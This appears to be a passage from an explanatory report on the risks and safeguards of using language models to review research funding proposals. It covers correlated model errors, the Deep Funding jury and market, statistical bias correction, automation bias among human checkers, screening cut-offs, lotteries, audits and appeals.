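Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Neither giving more accurate judges more weight nor using a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

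The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single model on 71.8%. On the other three tasks, the best model beat the panel. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best model, which a funder wouldn't have. The average panel member was right on only 67.5% of the items, so pooling still protects a funder against picking a poor model.

None of these tasks involved research. Baumann and colleagues compared human reviews with reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude for the 60 ICLR 2026 submissions in their rewriting test. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and 0.15 with the human scores. The AI reviews were also more alike in content and wording than human reviews of the same paper. Some of their comments would fit almost any paper. Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the real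 ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

They also analysed the conference's 75,800 reviews, 21% of which a detector classed as fully AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews were again more alike across papers, though the difference was much smaller than in the experiment. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score predicted the final decision better than the average AI score. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the human average was higher for the accepted paper 82% of the time, and the AI average 71%. Part of this gap may arise because most reviews were human, so the human average probably covered more reviews per paper and had more influence on the decision.

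Reviews with similar wording can make different criticisms, so Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used GPT-6 Luna to list the separate problems in each review and match those shared by two reviews of the same paper. Overlap, measured as the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list, rose at ICLR from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviews contained slightly more criticisms in 2027 than in 2026, but a third review added fewer new problems, 5.46 on average, down from 6.12.

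Over the two years, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. Rewriting old human reviews in a model's style raised the measured overlap by less than one percentage point, so style explains only part of the difference. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, perhaps because some reviewers used AI without leaving traces in the text. With more overlap, a funder gets fewer new points from each extra review, though the reviews aren't necessarily less accurate, since two reviewers may both have found a real flaw.

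Shared errors also matter when funders decide separately. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75^20) expected if the employers had chosen independently. Some of these applicants were no doubt weak, but the result suggests that a researcher rejected by one funder's model could also do badly with the next funder's.

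### Averaging experts from different schools

Because models have so much in common, a funder may gain more from people with different training and beliefs. Suppose reviewers from the same school of thought have an error correlation of 0.6 and the errors of different schools are unrelated. Six reviewers from one school reduce the error to 0.82. Two from each of three schools reduce it to

√((0.6 + 0.4/2) / 3) = 0.52

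Even one reviewer from each school reduces it to 0.58, which no number of reviewers from a single school could match.

Averaging independent scores reduces the effects of chance and of individual reviewers' harshness. It can also offset opposite prejudices between schools of thought if the panel is balanced. Funders have averaged scores for decades, and studies of reviewer agreement show that this makes scores more repeatable. Nobody has shown that a panel balanced by school of thought picks better research. Averaging fails if reviewers see one another's scores first, if one school dominates, or if all the schools share a prejudice, such as one against applicants from little-known universities.

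### A separate evaluator for each school

Experts are scarce, so a funder could instead build several models, each trained on the past scores of one school of researchers, such as those who use surveys or those who use interviews. This could correct a general-purpose model's tendency to apply the majority view everywhere. It would also let the funder see how each school would score every proposal, including the many that none of its experts has time to read.

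No study in research funding has tested such a set of evaluators, though the separate steps look feasible. Bao and colleagues trained a small model to predict scientists' preferences, and Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda changed GPT-4o mini's scores by having it take one side in a dispute between sociologists.

An attempt to imitate individual experts went less well. Allan Niemerg, who built the software for a jury that compares open-source projects, had a language model simulate the ten most active jurors. He calls the results lackluster in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The simulated jurors tended to pick the project that came first alphabetically, and to rate one project as worth five times as much as the other, regardless of the difference between them.

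These errors came from the underlying model, so every simulated juror made them. Evaluators for different schools would have the same problem if a funder built them all on one model. The poor result of the persona council, in which GPT-OSS-20B played five roles, also suggests this. A model trained on one school's scores will also learn that school's prejudices. That is intended here, but it makes the choice of schools and their weights decisive.

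### Deep Funding: a small jury that chooses between models

Niemerg's jury is part of Deep Funding, a project to divide money among the open-source software that Ethereum, a blockchain network, depends on. Much of this software is already in use, so the payments resemble retrospective rewards. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. He warns that if a funder relies on one AI system, people will find ways to trick it into giving them money. He prefers an open market of competing models, with a human jury to check them, as ForkLog reports.

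*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes the first version. Anyone could submit a model's estimate of each project's share of the value, with the shares adding up to 1. Jurors judged only a sample, comparing two projects at a time and stating which was more valuable and by how many times. The submission with the smallest error on the jurors' comparisons then set the shares for all projects.

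For one comparison, the error is

(ln(model's ratio) - ln(juror's ratio))²

Suppose a juror values project A at four times project B. A model that gives A 30% and B 10% has a ratio of 3 and an error of 0.08. A model that gives both 20% has a ratio of 1 and an error of 1.92, so the first model does better. One extreme answer can outweigh many ordinary ones. If the juror had said 999 instead of 4, the first model's error would have been 33.7.

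One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, reconciling this comparison with the others led to Solidity receiving about 25% of the money. The organisers have since used a formula for their prediction market that gives outliers less influence.

In the 2025 trial run, 30 entries competed to predict about 700 comparisons of 45 projects, and the organisers divided the funds according to the winning entry's shares. Two jurors who judged the same pair disagreed about which project was more valuable 40% of the time. Jurors also exaggerated the differences between projects. The median juror valued one project at five times the other, while the shares that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median ratio of 1.8.

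This much disagreement among jurors makes it hard to pick the best model. If jurors are equally skilled and make independent errors, a 40% disagreement rate means that each is right about 72% of the time. A model that judges about 70% of pairs correctly would then match the jurors' choices 59% of the time, and one that judges about 60% correctly would match them 54% of the time. The organisers held back about 220 comparisons for the final ranking, and with that number the worse of these two models would come out ahead about one time in six. With 30 entries, there are more chances for a worse model to win by luck. Averaging the best few entries would reduce this risk.

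Scoring models against a jury can screen out those with unusual errors, and it extends a few hundred human judgements to thousands of projects. It cannot remove the jury's bias, because a model that reproduces the bias scores better. One entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* used no information about the software and only calculated the 45 strengths that best fitted 374 of the jurors' comparisons.

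In the next round, worth $350,000, a prediction market sets each project's share. Traders buy a project's token if they think the jury would value it more highly than the current price implies, and they gain or lose money when the jury's scores come out. A project can buy its own token to raise its share, but it loses money on the trade if the jury values it lower than the price it paid implies.

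Yeung and colleagues expect a small jury's scores to be noisy and possibly biased, but argue that the market can correct for this. If traders know the jury's expected bias, b, they will push a project's price to w + b, where w is the project's true share. If they don't know b, they can only aim for w, so the organisers could keep the jurors' identities secret until trading ends. This works only if the bias is hard to guess, but anyone can estimate what jurors tend to prefer from the 628 trial-run comparisons that the organisers have published.

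The jury and the models are also becoming less independent of each other. The new software shows jurors an AI-generated recommendation for each pair. Niemerg based these recommendations on project rankings by David Gasquez, who also competes in the contests, and told the model to depart from the rankings less than 10% of the time. When jurors weigh the components that a project depends on, the software fills in suggested values for them to correct. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas treated these suggestions as the best predictor of the jury's answers because most jurors probably change only a few. If he is right, the contest partly measures how well models predict another model's suggestions.

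Recruiting experts proved harder than building software. About 20 jurors finished the task after a public launch that Buterin shared online, and most of the usable data came from personal requests. Niemerg recommends paying a project only if someone connected with it serves as a juror. That would fill the jury with people who know the software well but have an interest in the result.

*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a contest in which 11 entries predicted how $1.5 million would be divided among projects. The best had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. Useful predictors included a project's number of contributors and its popularity online, so a model could forecast funding accurately by tracking popularity, without judging merit.

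In his notes on *Deep Funding*, Gasquez points out that the project has no measure of success and needs a testable claim that it allocates money better than the alternatives. He also asks why the organisers don't pay projects directly according to the jurors' comparisons.

### Rewarding agreement between opposing groups

A proposal can have a high average score because one group loves it, even if another group considers it worthless. A funder could instead reward proposals that both groups support, for example by ranking each one by the lower of the two groups' averages.

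| Proposal | Survey researchers | Interview researchers | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

A and B tie on the average, but under the second rule A drops below both B and C. The rule removes an advantage that comes from one group's prejudice or from friends voting together, but not a prejudice that both groups share. It also favours proposals that nobody objects to, so a proposal that is outstanding by one school's standards may never win.

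Yeung and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a mild version for Deep Funding that gives priority to scores on which specialists and generalists agree. The nearest rule in use comes from crowdfunding for open-source projects, where a sponsor tops up the public's donations. *GIV-a-Palooza Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) explains that under this rule, "connection-oriented cluster matching", a project gets more from the sponsor when its donors support a wide range of projects. Gitcoin, which runs such funding rounds, describes the rule as protection against fake accounts. That purpose differs from finding the best projects, and donors are not expert reviewers.

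Any such rule depends on how the funder sorts people into groups. If reviewers can choose their own group, a few interview researchers could register as survey researchers and supply the missing support.

### Who chooses the experts?

The strongest objection to all of these methods is that whoever chooses the experts and their weights also chooses the viewpoint, and pooling may only make that viewpoint look neutral.

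Deep Funding illustrates the problem. Anyone with an Ethereum name can submit judgements, but a committee of three decides which ones count, based on the reasons given. One member helps run the round, and the other two come from a guild whose software was in the trial and is competing again. The organisers also added their own project to the list of candidates. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge that it "holds significant power" and ask for advice on its design.

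Gasquez reports that the choice of formula applied to jurors' judgments greatly changes how much each project receives. In the pilot, one formula gave 30% to the repository for proposed changes to Ethereum, which jurors did not consider reasonable. He also notes that weighting jurors by how close they are to the final result favours the average view, so a juror who rightly disagreed with everyone else would lose influence.

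One reply is that every method reflects a viewpoint, including a single model whose developer chose its training. A funder can at least publish a panel's membership, and critics can challenge it. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't show that any particular choice of experts is right.

A better reply is to calculate the ranking under several reasonable weightings. Suppose survey researchers give a proposal 5 and interview researchers give it 4. If the survey researchers' weight varies from 30% to 70%, the proposal's score varies only from 4.3 to 4.7. A proposal with scores of 6 and 2 would vary from 3.2 to 4.8. The weights hardly affect the first proposal, so the funder can concentrate on the second. Gasquez similarly proposes that developers, funders and users each keep their own set of weights.

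The retrospective on the prediction contest warns that organisers with several lists to choose from might pick the one that most favours their associates. A funder can avoid this by announcing the rule for choosing before it sees the results.

### When one expert is right and the others are wrong

Averaging can also put an unusual proposal at a disadvantage. Suppose one reviewer gives it a 6 and four others give it a 3. Its average is 3.6, so it ranks below a safe proposal that all five reviewers score 4. If the unusual proposal's true score is either 6 or 3, and p is the chance that the lone supporter is right, its expected score is 3 + 3p. The average of 3.6 corresponds to p = 20%, which treats all five reviewers as equally likely to be right. If the supporter is the only specialist, p may be higher, and the funder should prefer the unusual proposal if p is above 33%.

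A funder can't work out p from the scores, so it has to look at the reasons behind them. A wide spread of scores helps show where to look, but averaging loses that information. Someone could reread every proposal with a wide spread, or a panel could ask the lone supporter to explain. A funder could also let each expert nominate one proposal for a full discussion, whatever its average score.

In Kohli's results, disagreement between models helped identify doubtful cases. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When any disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Of the panel's 280 mistakes on 1,000 items, 251 were on disputed items. But 681 items were disputed, so a person would have had to check about two thirds of all the items to catch 90% of the mistakes. Checking only disputed items would have missed the other 29 mistakes, which were unanimous. If the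 models' errors had been independent, there would have been almost no unanimous mistakes.

A funder that rereads disputed proposals should therefore also check a random sample of the undisputed ones. It should look at who disagrees, too. If reviewers from the same school of thought give a proposal very different scores, one of them may have missed something, and another reading can help. If reviewers from different schools disagree, another reading may only add a vote to one side, and the funder has to decide openly which kinds of research it wants to support.

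### Adding a model to a human panel

People and models make partly different mistakes, so combining them could work better than adding more of either. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using a model to replace one of several reviewers, as a second opinion to check for bias, or to find outliers where all the reviewers may be wrong. They did not test any of these uses, but the table gives estimates based on their correlations for UKRI proposals, assuming that Gemma 3 27B's score counts as much as one reviewer's and that reviewers don't see it.

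| Who scores the proposal | Correlation with the average of unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B alone | 0.38 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

Adding this small model gives roughly half the benefit of adding another person. Replacing the third reviewer with the model would lower the correlation from 0.70 to 0.66. The model may be an acceptable substitute when a funder cannot find a third reviewer, but a human reviewer is better when one is available.

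Adding a stronger model might help more than adding another human reviewer. On Guo's conference papers, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the average of two reviewers more closely than a third reviewer did. These estimates again treat the reviewers' consensus as the goal.

The gain also depends on keeping the judgements separate. In Deep Funding, software maintainers received a list of their software's components with the AI system's suggested values already filled in. They typically corrected four to seven entries. One argued that a component deserved much more weight because of its part in upcoming work that the system had no information about. A combination should work this way, with a person supplying knowledge that the model lacks.

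But few corrections could mean either that the suggestions were good or that people accepted them too readily. To find out which, the organisers could hide the suggestions from a randomly chosen half of the jurors and compare the two groups' answers. A funder that wants an independent second opinion should collect the human scores before showing reviewers the model's score.

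## Which other safeguards work, and what do they leave uncorrected?

Pooling cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, but a funder can measure that bias and limit its harm, using methods that range from a statistical correction to a right of appeal. Much of the evidence for these methods comes from outside research funding, and several of them take up reviewers' time, which the model was supposed to save.

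### Correcting averages with a human-scored sample

Most work on biased model judges tries to build better judges, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes. Prediction-powered inference accepts the bias, measures it on a small sample and subtracts it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method from a technique that survey statisticians already used. People score a random sample of the works that the model has scored, and then

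corrected mean = model's mean over all works + mean of (human score - model score) in the sample

Suppose a model gives survey proposals an average score of 5.0 and interview proposals an average of 4.7. In the samples, human scores average 0.6 points lower than the model's for surveys and 0.3 points lower for interviews. Subtracting these differences gives both groups a corrected mean of 4.4. The model scored both groups too high, but surveys by 0.3 points more, and this relative bias explains the whole gap. A single correction for all proposals would have left the gap in place.

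For yes-or-no judgements, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected figure is right on average for any sample size. With a small sample, a single corrected figure can still be far off. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human scores per group and sets 15 as the minimum.

Even 30 human-scored examples per group may be too few for grant proposals. In the UKRI call with 524 proposals, the differences between the reviewers' and Gemma 3 27B's scores had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. With 30 proposals per group, the 95% confidence interval for a relative bias of 0.3 would run from about -0.1 to 0.7, so the funder could not rule out zero bias. It would need about 110 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size.

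The funder has to draw the sample at random and must not use the sampled proposals to improve the prompt, because the model would then look more accurate on them than on the rest. The funder still needs the correction when the model's scores agree closely with human scores. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected model scores produced the most false findings when agreement was "almost perfect", at 0.80 to 0.90. When a model makes few random errors, even a small consistent bias can look like a real difference between groups.

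The model's scores may add little to the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human scores the combination is worth, where n is the number of human scores, N the number of works and ρ the correlation between model and human scores:

effective number = n / (1 - ρ² × (1 - n/N))

If people score 50 of 1,000 proposals and Gemma's correlation with them is 0.26, adding its scores makes the estimate about as precise as 53 human scores would. Arawjo advises a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63) and suggests discarding the model's scores if ρ² is below 0.2. Even Claude Opus 5.5, with a correlation of 0.44 on conference papers, has a ρ² of only 0.19. These correlations are low partly because the human scores are noisy. The main benefit for a funder is therefore a measure of the model's bias, since the method does little to reduce the number of human scores needed.

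The method also corrects only averages. If the funder subtracts 0.6 from every survey proposal, the order of those proposals stays the same, and one that the model had underrated by 0.5 points is now 1.1 points too low. The method is therefore more suitable for national assessments, which pay departments according to the average quality of their work, than for choosing between applicants. It also treats the human scores as correct, so any prejudice that the human reviewers share remains in the corrected averages.

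### People who check the model's decisions

Someone has to read the proposals to correct individual decisions, but automation bias may lead that person to trust the model too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The paper also describes another study, in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether participants thought it came from a person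 or a machine.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine had used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

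Showing a checker the model's reasons may make the checking worse. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations with no AI advice, with bare recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. The written reasons increased reliance on the AI and may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the task alone. That applies to a page reference for a missing budget line but not to a paragraph on why an idea lacks ambition.

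A funder can arrange human checks in several ways. The table assumes 1,000 proposals, of which the model flags 170 for rejection.

| Design | Readings | Errors it can correct | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read only the flagged proposals | 340 short ones | Wrong rejections, if the checkers resist the model's verdict | Inflated scores for proposals that pass |
| One person scores a random tenth of all proposals without seeing the model's scores | 100 full ones | Few individual errors, but it shows how common they are and which groups they affect | About nine in ten wrong rejections |
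| Reviewers score every proposal before seeing the model's score | Every normal review | Most harm from deference to the model | The reviewers' own errors |

Checking only the rejected proposals concentrates effort where a mistake does most harm, but the checkers know that every proposal they read has been rejected. Suppose 10 of the 170 are good, and each checker working alone would recognise 70% of them. If either checker can save a proposal and their errors are independent, they lose 9% of the good ones, or about one. If knowing about the rejection lowers each checker's rate to 40%, they lose 36%, or nearly four. This may have influenced the "la Caixa" checkers, who both discarded a proposal that went on to win a grant. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that checkers have an incentive to agree with the algorithm, because a checker who disagrees has to justify a personal decision.

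Mixing unflagged proposals in with the flagged ones makes it harder for checkers to guess the models' verdict, but only if there are enough unflagged ones. In the foundation's trial, 13 of the 229 proposals were unflagged, so a checker who assumed that at least one model had flagged each proposal would have been right 94% of the time. An even mix would give checkers more reason to judge for themselves, but it would double the number of readings.

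A random sample is better for measuring how the whole system performs. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe periodic comparison with conventional human evaluation as common practice. The sample has to include enough rejections, though. If 7 of 170 rejected proposals are good, a random sample of 20 rejections will miss all 7 about 41% of the time, and the funder might wrongly conclude that the filter is safe.

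People rely less heavily on AI when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, though the evidence doesn't come from grant review. Recording their first decision also makes it possible to measure how often they defer to the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a standard measure, which counts how often people abandon a correct first judgement after wrong advice. A funder could record reviewers' scores before and after they see the model's score and count the changes, but without a correct answer it could not tell which changes were mistakes.

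### Restricting what the model may decide

Another safeguard is to give the model less power over decisions. Technopolis Group's *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it. Technopolis considers AI most useful for checking formal eligibility, such as deadlines and missing documents, where rules settle the answer.

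For judgements of merit, a funder could use a model to flag applications for a second look, but never to reject them. A mistaken flag then adds some reading time, and applicants the model fails to flag are no worse off than they would be without it. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) supports this role with evidence from a related task, choosing studies for a literature review. The models flagged studies that people had wrongly excluded and that the review would otherwise have missed.

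Funders could have to reread many proposals. If a funder had 1,000 proposals and reread every one that Gemma 3 27B placed in its top tenth but reviewers did not, the model's correlation of 0.26 implies that it would reread about 80. Many of these rereadings would only confirm the reviewers' decision.

Stanford Impact Labs tried a similar restriction in its 2025–2026 competition. Staff ran the normal process and showed the AI reports to the main decision-makers only shortly before they settled the shortlist. The reports influenced decisions on marginal proposals by raising points reviewers had missed, and also helped staff choose specialists for the next round. People still review every proposal, so the programme forgoes most of the time AI could save reviewers. The programme also found that AI could change some shortlisting decisions, possibly more in certain fields or methods, but could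 not yet tell whether this was bias or better judgement.

A model can also serve as one reviewer among several. If it has one of three equal votes, a relative bias of 0.3 points shifts the average by 0.1. But the model has less influence on the ranking if its scores vary less than the other reviewers' scores. Gemma's scores in the UKRI call varied about a third as much as the reviewers' average scores, so without rescaling they would rarely change the ranking. Rescaling them would increase both their useful influence and the effect of their bias.

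### Setting a cut-off that loses few good proposals

If a funder does let a model remove proposals, the cut-off determines how much harm its errors do. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) studied 959 proposals to a national programme in India, 323 of which a committee had sent to peer review. It compared the committee's choices with those of an unnamed language model and a simple search for hand-picked keywords. Both methods used each proposal's objectives to judge whether it fitted the call, which favoured research on policy over technology.

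| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals passed | 370 | 244 |
| Committee's choices kept | 255 (79%) | 148 (46%) |
| Committee's choices lost | 68 | 175 |
| Committee's rejections passed | 115 | 96 |

The language model did not pass more than half of the proposals the committee chose. This is partly because the model was stricter and passed 126 fewer proposals, but a smaller share of those it passed were the committee's choices (61% compared with 69%). The researchers had also added rules to exclude any proposal that contained certain out-of-scope phrases, which may account for some of the missed choices. The study shows how badly one strict set-up can fail at checking whether proposals fit a call, but not how well a current model could do this or how well any model judges merit.

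Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that funders should judge a filter mainly by its recall, the share of good proposals it keeps, because peer review can still reject a weak proposal that passes but cannot recover a good one that the filter removed. Recall alone isn't enough, since a filter that passes everything has perfect recall. A funder could decide what share of good proposals it will accept losing, then choose the filter that saves the most reviews within that limit.

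Rejecting a proposal only when two filters agree is one way to reduce losses. In the Indian data, the two methods agreed on rejecting 495 proposals. The keyword method had kept 255 of the committee's 323 choices, so removing only those 495 proposals would have lost at most 68 of the choices, and probably fewer. Reviewers would have received 464 proposals, 94 more than with the keyword method alone.

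The study tested only yes-or-no answers, which give the funder no cut-off to adjust. With numerical scores, a funder can run the model on past competitions, rank the proposals by score and set the cut-off below nearly all past winners. It should then test the cut-off on a later competition that was not used to set it.

Most funders have too few past winners to prove that the cut-off loses only a small share of winners. If none of n past winners falls below the cut-off, the true loss rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a loss rate above 5% therefore takes 60 past winners, and ruling out one above 1% takes 300. According to the handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues, "la Caixa" awards 25 to 33 grants a year, so it would need about ten years to collect 300 winners, and both the model and the research would change in that time. It is also hard to predict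 from past winners whether a proposal unlike any of them would fall below the cut-off.

The share of applications that a filter can safely remove may also be falling. Times Higher Education reported that only 5% fell below the quality threshold in 2025. At that rate, a filter that removed 170 of a funder's 1,000 applications would remove at least 120 that met the threshold.

### Drawing lots when scores are too close

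In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly weaker ones and draws lots among the rest. This addresses unreliable scores, which already make the order of closely matched proposals largely a matter of chance.

A funder can use the error in the scores to set the width of the lottery band. In the UKRI call, reviewers' average scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82. If the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.49, its typical error is 0.82 × √(1 - 0.49) = 0.59 points. If the scores follow a bell curve and there is money for 200 of 1,000 proposals, the funding line would be at about 5.06. A band of one typical error on each side would run from 4.47 to 5.65. About 60 proposals would score above the band and be funded outright. About 390 would fall inside it and enter the lottery for the other 140 grants, each with a 36%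 chance.

Small biases no longer matter within the band. If a famous university or a polished rewrite raises a proposal's score from 4.7 to 5.0, the applicant's chance of a grant stays the same. But bias still affects which proposals get into the band, so an applicant whose score drops from 4.6 to 4.3 because of the model's bias loses any chance of a grant.

A lottery also wastes some information, because scores inside the band still partly reflect quality. With a reliability of 0.49, a proposal that scores 5.5 should on average be about 0.4 points better than one that scores 4.6. A narrower band would waste less information but give more weight to noise. "la Caixa" has ruled out a lottery both before and after peer review, because it relies on its interviews.

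### Regular audits

A funder can use altered copies of proposals to detect a bias that nobody noticed during setup. Howell and colleagues call for routine audits, and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends investigating any significant gap in such paired tests. A funder should repeat these tests after every change of model or prompt, since results for one version may not apply to the next.

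Models make large audits practical. When GPT-OSS-20B reviewed proposals by section, repeated scores for the same proposal had a variance of 0.49. At that variance, a funder would need about 770 scores for each version to detect an average shift of 0.1 points four times out of five. No panel could provide that many, but a model can produce them without using any reviewer's time.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest a simpler check, comparing the share of women among leaders of flagged proposals with their share among all applicants. This uses real decisions, but a gap could have causes other than bias, such as differences between fields. Comparing a proposal with an altered copy isolates the cause, but only for features that the funder thought of and can change without changing the research. A funder can change an applicant's name, for example, but can't replace interviews with a survey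 and still have the same study.

An audit does not correct the bias it finds. Telling a model to be fair often reduces bias only superficially, according to research cited by Howell and colleagues. Blinding removes some of the information that leads to the bias. If bias remains, the funder may have to change the model or stop using it for the affected criterion.

### Telling applicants and hearing appeals

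Disclosure lets applicants and outside critics object before any harm is done. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that "la Caixa" tells applicants about its filter and lets them opt out. Stanford Impact Labs also offers an opt-out. The notice has to describe how the model can affect an application, which CRANE's did not.

Disclosing more detail also helps applicants tailor their proposals to the model, especially if the funder publishes the exact prompt. The funder could instead publish the model's role, the criteria and the audit results, and show the prompt only to independent auditors. That would make gaming harder, but applicants would have to trust the auditors.

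An appeal can correct an individual error that the other safeguards missed. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reported in 2024 that applicants to "la Caixa" could not contest a removal that the checkers had confirmed, and called this a major concern. Applicants usually cannot contest a decision after ordinary peer review either, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the filter is different because the checkers read only superficially and have an incentive to agree with it.

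Appeals help only the applicants who make them. To contest a rejection, an applicant needs to know the reasons for it, and the foundation's models don't give any. An appeal should also go to someone who has not seen the model's verdict. Otherwise, that person could defer to the model, as the first reviewer may have.

### Do the safeguards use up the time saved?

A funder that adopts most of these safeguards may save very little reviewing work. Suppose it normally gets three reviews for each of 1,000 proposals. The model flags 170 proposals, and two checkers read each one and put back 20. Removing the other 150 saves 450 reviews. The funder then sends a random 15 of the removed proposals to full review to measure the filter's errors, and another 30 because their applicants appeal. Those 45 proposals need 135 reviews, so the funder saves 315 reviews in total but adds 340 checks.

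| Cost in full reviews | A check takes a quarter of a review | A check takes as long as a review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews saved by the filter | 450 | 450 |
| Two checks of each flagged proposal | -85 | -340 |
| Random sample of removals | -45 | -45 |
| Appeals | -90 | -90 |
| Net saving | 230 | -25 |

In the better case, the funder saves 230 of 3,000 reviews, or about 8%. In the worse case, it does more work than before. The saving comes from quick checks, which are also the most likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

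The problem may grow as models improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research that found steady human checking becomes more expensive as errors become rarer, because people must stay alert while reading output that is almost always right. An organisation might then rationally choose to accept occasional failures.

UK funders faced a version of this trade-off when they considered automating part of the Research Excellence Framework. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe a study, begun before language models were a serious option, that tested 32 older machine-learning algorithms on journal articles. The most workable plan was to accept only high-certainty predictions, which covered a small percentage of the articles. The time saved did not justify the incentive this would have created to publish in highly cited journals, so the study advised against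 using the system in the 2029 assessment.

Some safeguards become relatively cheaper in larger competitions. Measuring a bias between two groups takes about the same sample for 10,000 proposals as for 1,000, so an audit costs about the same. Reviewers already score every proposal that passes the filter, which provides most of the human scores for the sample at no extra cost. The funder pays only for extra reviews of some removed proposals. If it reviews one in ten of these, it should count each of them ten times in the averages. The number of checks and appeals, however, grows with the number of rejections.

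A trial could show whether the whole arrangement is worthwhile. Newman-Griffis and colleagues propose randomly assigning applications to the ordinary process or to one with AI support, then comparing the awards and the time spent. Comparing awards would not show which good proposals the filter had removed, so reviewers would have to score the removed proposals too, without knowing that they had been removed. This would cancel the time saved during the trial, but the funder would learn from its own applications how many good proposals the filter loses and how many of those the checkers save.
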